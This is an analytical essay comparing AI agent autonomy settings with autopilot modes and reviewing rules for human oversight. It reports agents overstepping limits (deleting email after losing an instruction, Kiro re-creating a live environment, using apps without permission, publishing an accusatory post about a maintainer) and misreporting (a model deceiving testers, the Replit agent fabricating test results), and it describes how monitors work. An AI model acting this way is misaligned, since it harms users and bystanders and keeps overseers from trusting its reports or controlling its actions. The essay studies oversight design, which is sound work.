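Yue had told her agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". Her large inbox then made the software shorten the conversation, as Claude Code also does, and she said the instruction was lost as a result. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents this explanation as Yue's own. The agent went from proposing deletions to making them, and she got no notice of the change. This is the closest an agent has come to repeating Flight 401, because the user believed that a restriction was still in force.

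An agent can also exceed a target that is still in its instructions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model used outside tools and services without permission and tried to hide what it had or had not done.

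Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported progress on this problem. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

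These results support the reply that better models will solve the problem, but the next version fell short. A user could choose a setting that works well with one model and find it less reliable after an update, even though its label on the screen hasn't changed. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but most users could not run a comparable test themselves, so they have to rely on the developer's judgment.

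Deception also threatens the requirement that the screen always show what the agent is doing. An altimeter measures air pressure independently of the autopilot, so it shows a descent even if the autopilot is in the wrong mode. An agent's own progress report provides no such check. The Replit agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible, and it had also reportedly fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. The display should therefore come from the surrounding program's log of the commands it ran. The agent's own summary could appear next to it but should not replace it.

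### Limits outside the model

The most effective safeguard against an agent losing or exceeding an instruction is a limit that does not depend on the model. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against other requests. If Yue had given her agent an account that could read email but not delete it, the agent could not have deleted her email even after losing the instruction. A read-only connection to the database during the freeze would have protected Lemkin in the same way.

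Such limits must be correct, though, and an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows how they can fail. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks spending on Amazon's cloud, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises that report and Amazon's denial.

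Amazon blames user error and a misconfigured role with overly broad permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers asked about it. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson's statement that, by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action. Gizmodo answered that an AI agent made the error in this case, even though a person could have made it too.

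Amazon also says the claim of a second outage is entirely false. But The Decoder reports that several Amazon employees confirmed one to the Financial Times, and that a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Wang and colleagues treat the December case as at least the second of its kind and don't mention Amazon's denial. They also write that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems.

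Amazon says somebody had set an external limit too wide. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent also chose a drastic repair within that limit. A narrower role would probably have prevented the outage in either case, so the dispute matters less for designing a setting. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Companies could also give each agent its own account with only the permissions its task needs, rather than an engineer's access, which reflects trust in that engineer. The same precaution would have helped PocketOS, whose token could do far more than manage web domains.

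Permissions can't prevent every kind of bad action. An agent that is allowed to send email can send a rude one, and no access rule will detect that. Developers therefore also use monitors, which check whether an agent's actions fit the task. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes one that examines GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it has departed from the user's instructions. The monitor can pause or end the activity, and OpenAI admits that it may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

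Such interruptions could be common even with a good monitor. Suppose one task in 1,000 goes wrong, and the monitor stops 90% of those tasks but also 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 tasks it would stop 90 that had gone wrong and 999 that had not. Only about one stop in 12 would be justified, and users might start to dismiss them all. (The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever serious errors are rare.)

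External limits can therefore prevent most of the damage from an agent that forgets an instruction and much of the damage from one that goes beyond it. They don't solve the problem of an agent that stays within its permissions but misreads what the person wanted.

### Harm can reach people who never used the agent

An autonomy setting gives control to the user, who may not be the person the agent harms. One agent, while testing what it could do in a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list. When someone asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. Another agent submitted code to a software project, and the volunteer who maintained the project rejected it because AI had written it. The agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Neither the gym member nor the volunteer could change the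 agent's autonomy setting or stop it.

Aircraft passengers, like the outsiders an AI agent affects, never touch the controls, but their pilots share the danger, and passengers know that they are on an aircraft. Authorities also license the crew and certify the autopilot. The owner of a booking agent loses nothing when the agent causes a stranger to drop off a waiting list, and the stranger may never learn why. By default, most of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not tell the outsiders they deal with that they are AI.

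Part of this problem has a technical solution. The gym's booking system should have refused to let one member's agent change another member's booking, just as it should refuse a person who tried. Services can enforce their own limits on agents, and agents can identify themselves. But someone still has to decide which outsiders deserve protection and who is liable when that protection fails. The user has little reason to decide this well because the harm falls on others, and adding a middle position between OFF and CMD would not change that.

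### Does lower autonomy prevent these failures?

Wang and colleagues' study provides the broadest evidence on whether a setting with less autonomy avoids such failures. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles with "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

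The researchers coded 453 of the remaining 695 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the person was involved in everything the system did. The other 242 were high autonomy, where the agent took the lead and the person delegated, approved or observed. They then sorted the failures into 12 kinds. One incident could involve several, so the columns add up to more than 695.

| What went wrong | Low-autonomy incidents | High-autonomy incidents |
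|---|---|---|
| People didn't know it was an AI, or what role it had | 63 | 25 |
| People couldn't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| People couldn't see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |
| People couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| The agent went beyond what the person had asked | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 |
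| People saw the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or repair the result | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifted over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Permission for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 |
| People came to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 kinds of failure appear at both levels of autonomy. Agents went beyond the request in 38% of incidents at each level, though in different ways. At low autonomy, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. At high autonomy, Operator bought the eggs without being asked to. The largest difference is in failures that people saw but had no chance to stop, which make up 1% of low-autonomy incidents and 22% of high-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions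 from such differences because their databases contain only reported incidents.

The study supports a middle setting because many of the people in these incidents had few options between handing over a task and shutting the system down. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company switched off the whole feature. In an older case, an Amazon Alexa speaker began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and eventually the police came in and unplugged it. Wang and colleagues call for controls between full delegation and full manual work, so that people can limit an action beforehand, stop it while it is happening and reverse it afterwards.

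They also warn against relying on a lower autonomy setting, which in their view changes how an agent fails but not whether it does. An approval step may be missing for the one operation that matters, or the reviewer may approve requests without examining them. They are equally wary of safety tests that examine only the model, and of confidence built up over months without an accident.

The data don't fully support the claim about lowering autonomy. Nobody knows how many tasks people gave to agents at each level, so the counts can't show whether failures are rarer at low autonomy. A failure could appear at both high and low autonomy and still be much less likely at one of them. The categories also group very different problems together. Dependence on an agent, for example, covers both a teenager's attachment to a companion chatbot and the Tesla driver's reliance on Autopilot.

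Other limits come from the databases. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and those at high autonomy fall mostly in the later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. The researchers also checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed roughly 230 in all. None of the 23 needed a new category.

The study has no middle group, which is its main gap for judging CWS. It counts an agent as high autonomy whether the agent needs approval for its plan or only sends a summary afterwards. The incidents therefore show that people lacked intermediate controls, but not how well they would have done with them. Wang and colleagues propose testing this by keeping the model and task the same and varying how the agent is deployed. For each kind of failure, evaluators would check whether the user could have seen it, stopped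 it and undone it. An agent that took corrections perfectly between batches could still cause damage the user couldn't undo if its first batch deleted the backups.

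## Could regulators require such settings?

US aviation law does not require an airliner to have CWS. It sets conditions that an autopilot's modes must meet and lets the manufacturer choose which modes to include. The FAA's circular introduces its design advice on CWS with "if provided". A regulator following this approach would therefore start with how an agent's settings behave and let the developer choose which settings to offer.

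### What the law demands of an autopilot

The current rule for large aeroplanes, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a quick disengagement control on each pilot's control wheel. According to the FAA, a pilot should be able to find this control without looking and press it without shifting grip, and should be unlikely to press it by accident.

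The rule also requires the cockpit to show the current mode, any armed modes, and every transition and reversion. An armed mode is one the pilot has selected but that will engage only when a condition is met, such as reaching an altitude. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. The paddle on the L-1011 would not meet this requirement, because it could stay at Command after the autopilot had stopped holding altitude.

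When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and an audible warning distinct from every other cockpit warning. Engaging the autopilot or changing its mode may cause no more than a "minor transient", a disturbance that the crew can easily handle and that does not significantly reduce safety margins. The same limit applies to disengagement in normal conditions. In rare or abnormal conditions, the law allows a larger disturbance, even one that causes non-fatal injuries, but recovering must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

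The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot overrides it. The FAA advises that an autopilot designed to disengage on override should do so when the pilot clearly means to overpower it, and gives 25 pounds as a suitable force on some aircraft. Bumping the column while getting out of the seat should not disengage it. On Flight 401's aircraft, 15 or 20 pounds was enough to cancel altitude hold. A long, gentle push needs separate treatment because the automatic trim might gradually work against the pilot, and the aircraft would then lurch when the autopilot disengaged.

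The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an earlier edition of the circular, says experience in service showed that a mode display alone may not get a busy crew's attention. It advises manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed a mode change, and to add an alert if necessary. But it reserves sounds for mode changes for special cases, presumably because constant chimes would not help crews follow the changes any better than silence.

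The circular also calls for "bark before bite", an alert early enough for the pilot to take over before the autopilot disconnects. An autopilot can quietly compensate for ice on one wing or a weak engine until it reaches the limit of its authority and disconnects, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that suddenly rolls. Such an alert could have helped the crew of the China Airlines 747 in 1985.

### Turning the rule into tests for an agent

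Most of these demands have a reasonable equivalent for an AI agent.

| Demand on the autopilot | Test for an agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Quick disengagement by each pilot | Press stop at random moments in thousands of runs. No new action may start after a fixed delay, even if the model ignores messages | Yes |
| Indication of active and armed modes and of reversions | Change the agent's permissions by every possible route, and compare the screen with what the surrounding program allows | Yes |
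| No reliance on switch position | Select a setting and block it from taking effect. The screen must show the setting actually in force | Yes |
| Distinct warning on disengagement | Stop the agent or remove one of its restrictions without the user's involvement, and measure how many users notice | Partly |
| Only minor disturbance on normal mode changes | Switch settings in the middle of a task, then count half-finished records and unintended messages | Partly |
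| No hazard when the pilot overrides | Have a person edit a file the agent is working on. The agent must not undo the edit or lose it | Partly |

The stop test would be cheaper than testing aircraft, because software can run thousands of trials overnight. If a stop button fails with probability *p* on each press, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 1,000 and *n* at 3,000, this is about 5%. A developer whose button worked 3,000 times in a row could therefore be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 presses, at least in the conditions tested.

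Aviation's disengagement warning is only partly suited to AI agents, because different events are urgent. An autopilot needs a loud warning when it disengages because somebody has to fly the aircraft at once. An agent that stops halfway through a literature search usually doesn't need immediate attention. It is more often urgent when an agent loses a limit and keeps working, as when Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to ask before deleting email. A rule copied word for word from aviation would require a warning when an agent stopped, but might not require one when it lost a restriction.

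The disruption caused by a mode change is hard to measure in AI agents. A test pilot can judge a lurch in pitch against what crews routinely handle, but there is no common scale for comparing a half-written contract with a duplicate payment. An evaluator could instead test whether an ordinary user can restore the previous state within a set time, such as five minutes. This would work for a document but probably not for a payment.

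Override is hard to translate to AI agents because force on a control column shows how strongly the pilot means it, and a typed sentence has no equivalent of 25 pounds of force. But the advice about trim has a close parallel. An agent told to keep a spreadsheet in a certain format might restore a cell every time a colleague changes it. A test should check that the agent stops and asks after the first conflict.

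"Bark before bite" would also make a good test. Evaluators could give the agent a job in which a growing share of the records fail, and check whether it warns the user while it can still continue or only when it stops.

The rule requires a means of keeping the aircraft within an acceptable margin of its normal range of speeds, a requirement with no clear counterpart for an office agent. Nobody can define everything such an agent might safely do in the way engineers can work out the speed range of a given aircraft. A regulator would have to settle for limits on particular actions, such as deleting data or spending money.

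### What existing AI rules say about intermediate control

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand and monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to intervene or press a stop button that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

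An agent could often do the last of these, though an autopilot never could. In the example of the half-moved customer database, a stop button that froze everything partway through a record would arguably fail.

Article 14 does not clearly require a middle setting. It requires the ability to intervene in the system's operation *or* to interrupt it, so a supplier might comply by providing a stop button but no way to redirect the work. It also does not explicitly require the system to show the active mode or announce a reversion, though a court could find such a requirement in the duty to enable monitoring. Its most specific requirement is a strict approval step for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

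The article is also limited to AI in listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products. It would not normally cover a coding assistant or an agent that sorts a family's email.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others appear, suppliers have little official detail on what effective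 oversight looks like.

Even then, under the amended text in *AI Act Documents*, a system already on the market will have to comply only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities will have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Developers replace the models inside their agents every few months, so how many existing agents must comply will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change. It probably should, since a new model can change how an agent treats the same instruction.

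Outside the EU, the main efforts are voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy in advance and to require a person's approval at set checkpoints, such as before an action that can't be undone. This advice amounts to permissions plus approval prompts, which many products already have. The framework leaves mid-run steering to the organization.

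In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its announced priorities were industry-led standards, open protocols and research on the security and identity of agents. None of these requires an intermediate setting, but the work on identity could support one by making it easier to give each agent its own account with limited permissions.

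OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is closer to CWS in substance. Since 2025 it has called for models to work within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the subgoals they may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when they must pause for approval. The scope must also expire, which addresses the problem of an agent that keeps following an outdated target. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation.

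The Model Spec, however, is a company policy that OpenAI writes, interprets and can change, and users can't enforce it as law if an agent exceeds the agreed scope. It also mainly covers what the model should do, with much less on what the screen should show. OpenAI does seem to take the matter seriously, since it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for going beyond what people had asked. But users relied on OpenAI alone to make that decision, whereas airline passengers don't have to rely on Boeing alone for decisions of that kind.

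### Certificates for autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a system more like aircraft certification. A digital autonomy certificate would state the highest of the five levels at which an agent may operate. It would apply only to a particular combination of model, prompts and tools in a particular environment.

A developer would first write an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which argue that a system is safe in a given setting. The developer would send the case and a working copy of the agent to an outside body, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. This body would run its own private tests, then either issue a certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents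 could read the certificate in the certified agent's metadata.

Being able to see each agent's level matters when agents work together. A group of only operator-level agents would wait for somebody to assign tasks, while a group of only observer-level agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit the group. A developer who could see the levels might choose a better mixture.

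Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5, where the user only observes. Otherwise, a person or another AI gives it progressively more help until it reaches that rate, and the help it needed determines its level. With a threshold of 80%, for example, an agent might score 55% alone, 60% with approvals and 82% with advice, which would put it at level 3, where the user is a consultant.

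This procedure can misjudge an agent that needs help but doesn't ask for it. An agent that deletes duplicate files without checking with anyone, and gets half of them wrong, would fail the first round and might pass only when a person planned every step. The evaluation could therefore place it at level 1, even though in ordinary use it would go on deleting files with nobody involved. Evaluators should also record what the agent does when no help is available, especially whether it stops. The private tests could include this.

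Renewing certificates would be a practical problem. A new tool or a changed environment can invalidate the certificate. The proposal's example is a tool that can alter a database, and users add such tools themselves whenever they connect an agent to another account. A developer might change an agent's prompts every week, while an outside review could easily take a month. The proposal allows a faster review for minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor, and changing a few words in a prompt can have a large effect.

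A certificate would also not directly cover a middle position. It sets a ceiling on autonomy, which an agent could meet with a badly designed control or no adjustable setting. It would be most useful alongside tests like those in the table, which show whether a person can limit what the agent does.

### Regulating what appears on the screen

Feng and colleagues, in their study of 22 agentic systems, propose regulating the interface. Several countries already require marketing emails to have an unsubscribe link, and privacy laws require websites to offer certain choices. Inspectors can easily check a button, and requiring one can force changes to the agent itself, because a company that has to provide a working pause button has to build an agent that can pause.

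They identify six features that a law could require. Two are the interruption and takeover controls, which they treat as one feature, and watch mode. The other four are:

- a step-by-step view of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- rules that the user can write, including when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit
- a display showing that the agent is working in a sandbox, and whether the sandbox is still intact

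The editable memory comes closest to the visible target that a CWS-like setting needs. If Yue could have opened a list of her agent's standing instructions, she could have seen that one was missing. But she would have had to think to look, so the list would work better with an alert when an instruction disappears. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the view of the agent's reasoning, which may not match how the agent actually reached its decision.

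A law that required all six features would still not require mid-run steering in the CWS sense. A person could pause the agent, take over its browser or change its rules, but none of the features requires the agent to accept a new near-term target and hold it. A regulator could add this as a seventh feature. To test it, an evaluator would change the target partway through a task, then check that the agent switches to the new target, keeps following it and doesn't restart the task.

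Feng and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with features that companies have little reason to provide voluntarily. Many developers already show an agent's steps because customers like to see them, but few show the condition of the sandbox. By that standard, a legal requirement for mid-run steering may not be urgent, since some companies already offer it in their coding agents to attract users. Reliable alerts about lost restrictions look like a better target, because they would mostly reveal problems with the product, which companies have little reason to advertise.

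### Controls that exist only on paper

A developer can satisfy a rule with a control that nobody uses properly. A law might require a person to approve every dangerous command, and Anthropic's testers would have complied with it while letting most of the planted commands through. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a specialist named Walter complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it. Article 14 recognizes automation bias, but people who are made aware of the bias may still be subject to it.

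The best reply is to regulate results. A regulator could measure how many ordinary users notice an alert instead of checking whether the alert exists. If 95 out of 100 testers notice a change of mode within ten seconds, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%. The regulator could decide whether that is good enough for the task and repeat the test after two hours of use, when people have begun to click through prompts. The FAA already encourages manufacturers to evaluate whether their displays keep crews aware of what the autopilot is doing.

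*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further by supporting researcher Ben Green's proposal to move from human oversight to institutional oversight. An organization would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, and the public would have a democratic say in approving it. This process would suit a government agency that decides on benefits, but it would be far too slow for someone who wants an agent to book a train, so it can't replace controls that work during a task.

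### Rules that preserve bad designs

Fixed rules can also outlive the technology they were written for. The FAA issued *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* in 1968, before the L-1011 entered service, and did not cancel it until 2006. According to the FAA's record, the present rule was proposed in August 2004 and took effect almost two years later, in May 2006. In about the same length of time, coding agents went from giving occasional help to working alone for most of an hour.

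If a government had required Claude Code's constant prompts in early 2026, it would have held back the automated reviewer, which did better in Anthropic's experiment. Requiring a CWS-like setting today could be a similar mistake, because no trial has shown that steering an agent gives better results than approving its work.

In aviation, the binding rule sets broad requirements, and its wording hasn't changed since 2006. For example, a pilot who overrides the autopilot must not create a hazard by doing so. Details such as the 25 pounds of force are in a nonbinding circular, which the FAA can revise more easily. A law on agents could likewise require that a person can always stop the agent, and nonbinding guidance could specify how many seconds stopping may take.

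This arrangement has drawbacks. Broad wording has little effect until someone specifies the details, as the late European standards show. The American rule, as the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) explains, covers new designs and significant changes to existing ones. That may be why new 737s kept their automatic reversion to CWS until about 2015, even though the FAA's guidance advised against it in most modes. Old software should be easier to fix than old aircraft because a developer can update every copy at once, so a law on agents could reasonably give existing products much less time to comply.

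### Who answers when nobody could have stepped in?

If the law requires a stop button and an approval prompt, a developer can blame the user after an accident for not pressing the button or reading the prompt, even though the user may have had no real chance to intervene. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in about nine seconds, so a person who takes half a minute to answer a phone alert could not have prevented it with a stop button.

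The aviation rule forbids hazardous deviations from the flight path even when the autopilot malfunctions. It lets the manufacturer assume that the pilot will start to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time", but the manufacturer can rely only on corrections that a pilot can make. A law on agents could similarly treat human control as a safeguard only where tests show that typical users can see the problem and act on it before the harm occurs. For a deletion that takes nine seconds, the developer would need another safeguard, such as a permission limit or a backup the agent cannot access.

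Responsibility would often still be divided. At PocketOS, the agent's developer, whoever left the access token within reach, and the service that made the token so powerful all played a part, and a stop button would not change that. Article 14 makes a similar division in advance, between measures the supplier builds into a system and measures the supplier identifies for the organization using the system to carry out, but it doesn't settle who pays compensation.

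Users should carry more of the blame when they knowingly remove a protection, such as by switching on a mode called "bypass permissions" after a clear warning. But if a safer mode interrupts people every few seconds, its developer can expect many of them to leave it, as many Claude Code users did. A regulator could ask developers to report how many users turn off a protection, because the design is partly at fault when large numbers do.

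Employers need a separate rule because, however good a supplier's controls are, a company could still give one employee more agents than anyone can supervise, and that employee would be formally responsible for them. Aviation regulators set minimum crews and limit pilots' hours of duty. The equivalent for agents would be a limit on how many one person may supervise, based on how often the agents need attention and how quickly they can do damage.
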